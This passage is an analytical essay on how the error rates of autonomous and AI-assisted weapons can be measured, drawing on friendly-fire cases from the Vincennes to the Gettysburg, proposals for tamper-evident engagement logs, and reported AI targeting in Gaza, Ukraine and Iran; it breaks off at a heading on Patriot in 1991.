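On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, has an automatic mode, but it was the captain who decided to fire. He had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

In a review included in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, although the recorded data showed otherwise. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains the misidentification. An operator picked up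 a military identification (IFF) signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and attributed it to the airliner as it took off. Another sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and the flight was late.

The equipment made these mistakes easier to make. Operators had to adjust the IFF system by hand to follow a moving aircraft, and the chairman recommended considering a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also cleared the captain of blame and held Iran mainly responsible. An outsider might not accept that judgement from the armed forces that fired the missiles.

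Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly cite this as a case of people misreading good data, but it does not show that the machine would have spared the airliner. The chairman wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment".

### Patriot, 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator has to authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, says that crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and shot down no friendly aircraft. (Whether they hit the Scuds is disputed.) There were reports of close calls, but the Army was very pleased with the system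 and then cut crews' training and experience. Hawley warned in 1992 that this was a mistake.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as a radar-seeking missile. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed without its crew knowing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would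 probably have changed its classification.

The American account was narrower. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed about the IFF but listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria and the rules themselves. An auditor would record a targeting error by the weapon from the British finding, but might record only a broken aircraft part from the American one.

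After the Tornado was lost, commanders put launchers on standby so that people could check targets again before firing. Hawley explains that this safeguard failed eleven days later, when radar interference made Patriot report a missile that didn't exist and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found an American F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

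The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, but there are several ways to turn them into an error rate:

| Divide the two mistaken attacks by | Result |
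|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% |
| 41,000 friendly flights | About 1 in 20,500 |
| 2.46 million possible sightings | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The last figure assumes that each of 60 Patriot units could have seen every flight, which is surely too generous, though the board put the possible sightings in the millions. Hawley (2008) called the 18% rate unacceptable in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a report on a *60 Minutes* investigation, gives three friendly targets in 12 uses, or 25%. It may have counted the F-16 that the radar locked on to.

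For a pilot flying overhead, the rate per flight matters more than the rate per engagement. Neither rate shows whether the weapons chose targets as well as their crews would have, because nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the crews would have attacked if they had identified every target themselves. The 18% rate per engagement is also very uncertain. If the engagements were independent, two errors in 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

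### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

In December 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. The jets appeared on screen as "unknown", and the ship's crew believed they were anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

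Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes serious equipment faults. The ship's IFF kept failing, and the sailors on duty didn't know it was out of action. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. The Navy later found the IFF software problem in ships across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown.

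The Navy's press release on the investigation, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. It doesn't mention the IFF or the software, so a database compiled from official summaries would record the incident as purely human error.

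Calculating a rate of mistaken attacks requires the number of friendly aircraft the *Gettysburg* tracked. The investigation also counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy since October 2023, but that figure can't be used instead because it covers many ships and doesn't count friendly aircraft.

Problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) contributed to the *Vincennes*, Tornado and *Gettysburg* shootdowns, although Wood gives IFF as one reason for thinking that air defences face few hard choices. The weakness predated 2003. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too few aircraft were identified in earlier exercises. The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

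### Two cases from 2026

On the night of 1 March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during a war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. A ground-based missile system, which could have had an automatic mode, was rumoured to be responsible. According to The War Zone, the *Wall Street Journal* then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot them down. Anyone who relied on the early accounts might have wrongly counted the three losses as errors by an autonomous weapon.

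On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East, and the F-16's pilot ejected. The military attributed this to "incorrect targeting", and Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that the Pentagon would not call it friendly fire. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) used that term, citing Central Command. A search of official statements for "friendly fire" could miss the case.

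If a pilot chose the target in each case, these are human errors and belong in the comparison too. The pilots' record is incomplete in the same way as the machines', because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft pilots correctly left alone.

### Whose error was it?

| Case | Equipment problem | Human error | What triggered the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Awkward IFF controls and displays | Misread the signal and the altitude | The captain's order |
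| Tornado | Classified a jet as a missile | Codes not loaded, too much trust in the system | The crew's decision |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that didn't exist | Made launchers ready in automatic mode | The automatic mode |
| *Gettysburg* | Faulty IFF and data link | Poor coordination, wrong decision to fire | The captain's decision |

Only the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown clearly fits the definition of an attack by an autonomous weapon. Counting only such attacks would leave out the Tornado, even though the computer erred first and the weapon's crew had little chance to correct it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation alone was probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it. Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

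It makes more sense to count the errors of the machine and crew together and separately record what the machine recommended, because a record of shots alone doesn't show how accurate the machine was. If a system wrongly marks ten friendly aircraft as hostile and its crew stops nine of the attacks, the combat record shows one error, but a fully autonomous version would have made ten. A crew can also cause an error by overriding a correct machine and shooting.

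### What a clean record supports

An autonomous weapon with 30 recorded engagements and no recorded mistakes could still have an error rate of up to 9.5%, according to the formula for faultless runs at 95% confidence. This assumes that someone checked every target and that the engagements were independent. If only half of all mistakes are discovered, the limit doubles to 19%. If the manufacturer picked the 30 engagements from a longer list, they can't be used to set any limit.

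Patriot could have had a clean record in 2003 and been just as faulty. It made one mistaken attack per 20,500 friendly flights. At that rate, and assuming independent errors, it had about a 14% chance of getting through all 41,000 flights without one. Something like this may have happened in 1991, when the close calls left no wreckage to investigate.

The known failures are also unrepresentative. Most of the victims were friendly aircraft, which their own side counts and investigates when one goes missing, and the *Vincennes* hit an airliner with a passenger list. If a radar-seeking missile destroys a civilian transmitter behind enemy lines, the military that fired it may record a success. Even when a military investigates, it may not publish everything. According to Air Force Times, the Navy redacted many of the conclusions about the *Gettysburg*.

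### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel said that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" those troops. It described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

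The panel's wording doesn't establish that a robot killed people without a human choosing them as targets, though many news stories read it that way. The panel grouped the Kargu-2 with other weapons, and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator choosing targets over a video link. The panel also didn't confirm that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in denying the story, though it had earlier advertised the drone's autonomous abilities.

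The Kargu-2 case can't be used to calculate a reliable error rate, because nobody has published the number of attacks, who was hit, or which mode the operators used. Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 was there, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the weapon or its operator picked the target. The same uncertainty affects any weapon that can select targets either autonomously or under an operator's control, including the Phalanx and Patriot.

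### From the open sea to a town

Even a complete and nearly perfect record of ship defences would be weak evidence about a weapon that picks out fighters in a town. A gun like the Phalanx searches for small, fast objects approaching its ship, and very few civilian objects fit that description. In a town, fighters and civilians walk at the same speed and may wear the same clothes, and a sensor often can't detect what distinguishes them.

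Patriot had trouble with a much smaller change. One of its engineers told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving there during a nuclear attack would have been hostile. Patriot used similar logic lower down, where aircraft also fly, and in 2003 friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Patriot was correct in 82% of its engagements. With one friendly flight per missile and the same error rate per flight, it would have been correct in more than 99.9%.

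Horowitz, who is generally less worried about autonomous munitions, expects the risk to grow as machines do more to distinguish targets from non-targets, for example in drones patrolling for insurgents. Wood argues that each weapon has to be judged in its own setting, so he would probably agree that success at sea doesn't prove anything about performance in towns.

Navies have long kept automatic guns mostly to places where the guns work. This record suggests that commanders can respect such limits, at least when breaking them would endanger their own ships and aircraft.

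A weapon can also become acceptable because it is familiar, even if it is not accurate. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, argue that how states use weapons shapes what they regard as appropriate force, often without any formal decision. Automatic guns may have gone unopposed for decades as much because states grew used to them as because the guns performed well.

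### A record that would count

A useful record would have an entry for each time a crew switched the weapon on, whether or not it fired. Each entry would give the mode, the software version, the conditions, the number of objects the weapon assessed, and each time a person stopped or overruled it. Investigators independent of the crew would establish what the targets really were in every attack or a random sample of attacks, and check a sample of the objects the weapon left alone. Crews doing the same task without the automatic mode would need a matching record.

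Air defence is the easiest place to start testing. An army could run the automatic mode with the launchers disconnected and record what it would have attacked, while a crew identified the same aircraft without seeing the computer's answers. Flight plans and radar recordings would later show what most of the aircraft were. If the machine marked none of 41,000 friendly flights as targets, and the flights were independent, the army could be 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below about 1 in 13,700. It would need separate trials to see whether the machine also recognised real attacks.

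A weapon meant for a town could monitor a street in the same way, with its gun disconnected. But there is no equivalent of a flight plan for pedestrians, so investigators would have to find out who they were, and some pedestrians would have good reasons to hide their identities.

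## Recording what the weapon saw and did

An autonomous weapon could automatically produce much of a useful combat record because its sensors already turn what they detect into data. For every attack, its computer can save those data along with the label it gave the target, its confidence score and the commands it received. When a soldier shoots at a truck, by comparison, the record consists of the soldier's memory and perhaps a written report.

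Supporters of autonomous weapons count such recording as an advantage. Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers alone partly because robots working alongside troops could monitor everyone's conduct on the battlefield and report violations. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator who urged great caution about such weapons, accepted in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a robot's "digital trail" might allow closer scrutiny than soldiers often get. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that automatic logs could help investigators examine how a weapon performed and how people used it.

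The argument is credible because investigators now have little to work with. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports complaints that military investigators often have poor recordings or none, trust military sources over civilian ones, and treat each incident as a one-off. Logs would supply recordings and make repeated errors easier to spot, but they wouldn't correct the bias toward military sources, since logs are military sources too. SIPRI also warns that a log of a machine-learning system may contain its inputs and outputs without explaining how it got from one to the other. Without that explanation, an error is harder to fix, though investigators can count it just as easily.

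### What to store

An engagement log is the stored record of what a weapon sensed, computed and did in one attack. A log that a tester could use might have these fields:

| Field | Contents | Why a tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Weapon, attack number, software version | Links errors to a version, and gaps in the numbering reveal missing logs |
| Settings | Target profile, minimum score for firing, permitted area and time | Shows whether the crew kept to the permitted conditions |
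| Command history | Who switched the weapon on, and every approval, override and cancellation | Separates the machine's errors from the crew's |
| Sensor data | Raw images, radar or sound from before, during and after the attack | Lets other people judge the target and rerun the software |
| Classifications | The label and score of every object detected, attacked or not | Counts the civilian objects that the weapon left alone |
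| Action | Time, place, target, and whether the weapon fired | Tells investigators where to go |
| Faults | Jamming, lost images, failed sensors | Helps explain gaps and errors |
| True identity | Blank until investigators fill it in | Provides the answer to score against |

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes prototype software that records part of the command history. It makes an operator accept each of a mission's grounds for using lethal force and then type their name. If the robot refuses to fire, the design lets two people with separate codes overrule it, then logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. A tester would want the same kind of record for attacks that the crew cancelled, because each one may be a machine error that the crew caught.

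The raw sensor data are the most valuable field in the log and the largest. Testers can use them to check that the software gives the answer that was logged, and to try a newer version on the same scene. But an American warship produces about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, and the Navy keeps only a minuscule share, according to *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026). A practical compromise would be to keep all the data from around the time of each attack, plus short recordings from randomly chosen moments when the weapon was on but not attacking.

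### Making changes visible

An army could edit an embarrassing log before showing it to anyone. A cryptographic hash function makes such edits detectable by turning a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. So an army can give an outsider the code soon after an attack without revealing anything useful, and hand over the file a year later. If the outsider calculates the same code from the file, nobody has changed the file since the army handed over the code.

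Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, built a verification scheme on this idea. They wanted to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons that would still allow remotely controlled ones. The same drone can be either, depending on its software, and an army could load different software as soon as the inspectors left. So they proposed checking after each attack that a person had ordered it:

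1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to inspection, stores the record's hash and the time of the order to attack.
3. The station sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires. The order must come before the shot.
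4. The army keeps the full record, while inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes.
5. Later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks and checks them against the hashes.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests that the organisation wait months, until the records no longer matter to the fighting, and then pick attacks to check, either at random or because something looks suspicious. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. He says researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat.

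A cheater could feed false data into the log before the computer calculates the hash, which would then protect a forgery, or could leave an attack out altogether. Numbering the attacks and including each log's hash in the next log would expose a deletion from the middle of the series. The glass box on the weapon would also help reveal omitted attacks, because Gubrud and Altmann want it to detect shots independently of the weapon's own computer.

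The scheme proves that a human was in control, but it does not measure accuracy. If an operator deliberately attacked a bus full of civilians, the records would pass every check. To measure accuracy, the organisation would also need the software version, the classifications, a sample of what the weapon did not attack, and independent evidence of what each target was. An autonomous weapon would have no operator's hands on the controls to film, but the hashes, the deposit and the later checks would work the same way.

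Random selection is especially useful for measuring accuracy because it stops the army from choosing its best cases. Suppose an army deposits hashes for 10,000 attacks and the inspectors pick 300 at random. If investigators find that all 300 targets were lawful, the inspectors can be 95% confident that about 1% of the attacks or fewer were mistaken. If the army can produce only 285 of the records, the inspectors should treat the other 15, or 5% of the sample, as possible mistakes.

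No such organisation exists, and the diplomats in Geneva have made little progress towards requiring logs. Before their March 2026 session, some participants pointed out that the draft text lacked previously agreed wording on traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### How logs fail

Many loitering munitions destroy their memory when they explode, so any data they haven't transmitted are lost. Data from the last moments before impact, when the camera is closest to the target, are the hardest to save. Altmann suggests that such weapons send their data to the control station before they strike, and that the station calculate the hashes. The log would then stop just before impact.

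Jamming can prevent even that. The army can count the missing logs by comparing the number of weapons launched with the number of logs received, but it is hard to correct for what they would have shown. Heyns pointed out that states want autonomous weapons partly to keep fighting when communications fail, so logs may be missing from many of the attacks in which autonomy matters most. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 attacks and the army receives 700 logs, of which seven show mistakes. The error rate in the recorded attacks is 1%. If 10% of the 300 unrecorded attacks were also mistaken, the rate across all 1,000 is 3.7%.

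A complete log can also be wrong. If the software mistakes a plywood rocket launcher for a real one, the log will contain a picture of what looks like a launcher, the label "launcher" and a high score, with nothing to show the error. The United States suggests that weapons could automatically flag unusual uses for review, much as banks flag suspicious payments. This might catch a crew using a weapon outside its permitted area, but it probably wouldn't catch a high-scoring misidentification in an attack that looked routine.

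Missed targets are harder still to find. If a weapon flies over a camouflaged gun without detecting it, the gun won't be in its list of detected objects. Someone reviewing the random recordings might spot the gun if the sensor picked it up. If no one does, the army may not learn of the error until the gun fires.

The owner of the log also decides who sees it. SIPRI notes that outside investigators depend on states' willingness to share information, except when the investigators act under a binding UN Security Council decision. If an army has deposited a hash of the log, others know that the record existed and can tell when the army refuses to share it, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a mistake or protecting a secret.

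### Finding out who was there

Investigators have to fill in the last field of the log from other evidence. They can visit the site to identify a wrecked vehicle and look for weapons or ammunition. SIPRI points out that this may not be feasible while fighting continues or when access is limited.

Witnesses can supply facts that no sensor recorded, such as who owned the truck and whether soldiers had borrowed it that morning. But they may be frightened, mistaken or loyal to one side. Images from another drone or a satellite can cover the hours before the attack and show, for example, that the truck came from a farm rather than an ammunition depot. But if the army that carried out the attack supplies those images, it could withhold any that weaken its case.

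Labelers should classify the targets before seeing the machine's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already been given. Labelers also need to be able to answer "unknown" and to report how often they did.

Heyns proposed making it a condition of using autonomous weapons that someone review all footage of lethal attacks, whoever died. Reviewing them all matters because investigators who look only at attacks that may have killed civilians can count mistakes but can't calculate what share of all attacks were mistaken. Investigators could review every video but couldn't visit every site, so they would have to visit a random sample.

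### Ukraine's strike videos

Ukraine already records strikes on a large scale. Its president said that drones hit 819,737 targets in 2025, or about 2,250 a day, and that the country had recorded every hit. If an analyst took 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 70 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day.

Units use the recordings to claim points for hits, which they spend on new equipment. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv check each video and decide whether the unit hit the target or destroyed it. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. This partly solves the problem of munitions that destroy themselves, because a surveillance drone can film the result after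 the attack drone's camera stops working.

In March 2026 Ukraine opened a platform where allies can train AI models on its footage from the same war, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that the archive holds more than two million hours of drone video and grows by over five terabytes a day. It includes millions of labelled images. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukraine already uses the data to train networks that detect targets for DELTA, its battlefield information system.

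Steckler and Winter-Levy explain that partners may train on the videos but may not take them away. The restriction is meant to preserve Ukraine's bargaining power, but it would also be useful for testing. Ukraine could hold back some footage, run a manufacturer's model on it and report the score without showing the manufacturer the footage.

The archive would still be a poor source for an error rate. Units submit videos to earn points, so they have no reason to include misses and good reason to withhold attacks on civilians. Jamming causes many drone missions to fail, and those flights may leave little usable video. One soldier complained to the BBC that units claimed each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled, which would inflate the count.

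The rewards also affect which targets appear in the footage. Ukraine raised the value of killing an infantryman from 2 points to 6 and later to 12, partly because Russia was sending forward more small groups of soldiers. Videos used to train a model would therefore include more soldiers because of the higher reward as well as the change in Russian tactics. UNITED24 Media describes footage of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including people jumping aside and drivers swerving. Such clips are useful for teaching software to follow a target, but they probably show few of the civilians, such as farmers and delivery drivers, that it must learn not to attack.

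The most serious problem is that the analysts check whether a drone hit its target, not whether the target was lawful. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a pair of videos. In the first, a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The second shows his body. Raised hands can be a sign of surrender, but he was also running, and lawyers might disagree about whether he was surrendering. The second video confirms that he was hit but doesn't help settle that question.

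### Recording the soldiers too

Keeping better records only for machines could make the comparison with humans less fair. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 3 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles they see but report only half of these mistakes, while a machine wrongly attacks 2 in every 1,000 and its logs record both. The official figures would be 1.5 for the soldiers and 2 for the machine, so the machine would look worse even though it made fewer mistakes. If there were no figures for humans, supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons could each assume whatever human error rate suited their argument.

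Soldiers' reports are unlikely to fill the gap. In the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq that Arkin cites, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. The survey didn't measure how many actually kept quiet, and the question covered deliberate harm as well as mistakes, but it still suggests that a count based on reports would be too low.

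Body cameras on troops, which SIPRI mentions as one way to record what they do, would help because footage could reveal shootings that nobody reported. But a camera on a soldier's chest may not film what the soldier was looking at, and it can't record what the soldier believed. The army would also have to keep footage from patrols that didn't shoot, because it would include the civilians whom soldiers correctly left alone.

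The robots that Arkin suggests could watch soldiers would provide a camera that the soldiers don't control. However, if the robot's software selected which incidents to report, its mistakes would end up in the soldiers' record. Arkin also expects that a robot's presence might make soldiers behave better. That would be good for civilians, but the autonomous weapon would then be compared with soldiers who knew they were being watched.

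Remotely flown drones offer the best comparison available now, because the pilot and the software can work from the same video. Human pilots carry out most of the strikes in Ukraine's reward scheme, so its archive is already a partial record of human targeting. If the archive includes whole flights, a tester could draw some at random, have investigators establish what the targets were, and compare the pilots' decisions with those the software would have made. The pilots made their decisions in a real war, which no test range can reproduce.

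Even this comparison would favour the pilot in one respect, because the pilot chose where to point the camera. Software flying the drone might have approached from a worse angle or never looked at the truck. The result would also apply only to drone pilots, not to infantry, who see less and are often in more danger. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has extended the points scheme to snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation, so records of their attacks will accumulate too. But as long as the scheme awards points only for successes, those records will leave out most of the mistakes.

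## Checking accuracy claims made in wartime

Armies at war rarely show outsiders their engagement logs, but accuracy figures reach the public through leaks, interviews and press conferences. Even without seeing the data behind a figure, a reader can ask five questions about it.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at what? | Hitting a chosen target is a different skill from choosing a lawful one |
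| Out of how many? | Four successes could come from five attempts or from 500 |
| Judged by whom? | People who built or used a weapon have reasons to score it generously |
| Against which ground truth? | Checkers who rely on the weapon's own data will repeat its mistakes |
| In which period? | Software, settings and enemy tactics can change within weeks |

Several of the systems below only advise people, so they are not autonomous weapons. They are still relevant because an autonomous weapon would have to do the same recognition with nobody to reject a bad suggestion. Human approval can also be a weak check. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that one person supervising several systems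 could spot a wrong recommendation in time.

### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, six intelligence officers, said the system had marked about 37,000 people at its peak. They said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. They also said some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

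The 90% is the share of Lavender's marks that were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, it marked 3,700 of them wrongly. The same errors look much smaller as a share of everyone who wasn't a militant. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, so if Lavender assessed all of them, it wrongly marked about one in 600 non-militants. Neither figure measures how many militants it missed.

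A random sample of that size is a reasonable check. With 300 names, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. The checkers' judgments are more doubtful, because they worked for the army and would have repeated Lavender's errors if they used the same intelligence. They also checked whether people belonged to an armed group, which is not quite the same as being a lawful target. One source complained that the training data included civil defence workers. The number of people marked also varied with the minimum score, so the accuracy found at one setting might not hold at another.

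The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, but did not give its own error rate to compare with the 90% figure.

### Maven against human analysts

Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's recognition software, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. This is a rare published comparison of people and a machine at a similar task.

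The report did not give the number of tanks. If the soldiers and the software had each tried to identify 100 tanks, a gap of 24 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but with 20 each it could. The figures also don't include how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank, which matters more to the performance objection. They describe the software of early 2024, so they are poor evidence about the version in use now.

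Even correct recognition may not prevent a mistaken attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The commander on the ground called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the attack was a mistake, but a test of vehicle recognition would have scored the detection as correct.

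### Hit rates in Ukraine

A 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare reported that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also reported that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a hit takes about seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and fewer than two at 75%.

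The improvement is plausible, because jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact, and software can steer the last stretch without it. But in most of these drones a person picks the target first. The figures therefore measure how accurately drones hit a chosen target, so a drone that accurately hit a bus would count as a success. The study also doesn't give the number of flights, so readers can't tell whether the 70–80% comes from a whole campaign or from a few skilled units.

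### Thirteen thousand strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and planning platform that grew out of Project Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through this platform to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets were struck in the first month. Several strikes can hit one target, so the basic count isn't settled.

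Neither number measures accuracy. If 1% of the strikes were mistaken, there would be about 130 mistakes, and if 5% were, there would be 650. Nobody has published a check of a random sample that could distinguish between these rates. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that doesn't show how many of the targets were lawful. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said much the same about Aegis after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

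Figures from other tests don't show whether wartime accuracy claims are true. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those error rates are a good reason to test models before relying on them, but recalling facts unaided is a different task from ranking targets using intelligence files.

Some errors are not included in counts of strikes because people catch them first. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated that spring, which falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Someone had used AI in producing the report, and the military had begun planning a response. The public knows about this only because unnamed sources told CNN.

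### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a toll of at least 175, most of them children. Other accounts put it at just over 150, including at least 123 children.

A preliminary military investigation found that American forces were responsible for the strike on the school. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, officers at Central Command generated the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the building as part of the military base next door. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. On this account, people made the error when they chose the target, and the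 missiles went where they were sent.

The part AI played is less clear. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summarising this, has an overstated headline, since the officials described several causes and the Pentagon had published no finding that blamed AI. Chennamkulath (2026) gives a more careful account in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in which the intelligence record was not updated after the site changed, and the error then passed through an AI-assisted process.

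These accounts don't establish the facts a tester would most need: whether software proposed the school, ranked it, or merely displayed a target that people had already chosen; what the officers saw and how long they spent on it; and whether newer images were available that a person or program could have compared with the record. An outsider therefore can't tell whether people, software or both made the error. It is also unknown how many of the other 13,000 strikes relied on records as old as this one.

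More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Members of Congress say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, has publicly recorded the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. This record is good evidence of who was killed, but it can't show how the school got on to the target list.

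Central Command has since tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, since software can compare thousands of old records with recent images faster than people can. But the public doesn't know how often the new checks would miss a base that had become a school.

### Patriot in 1991

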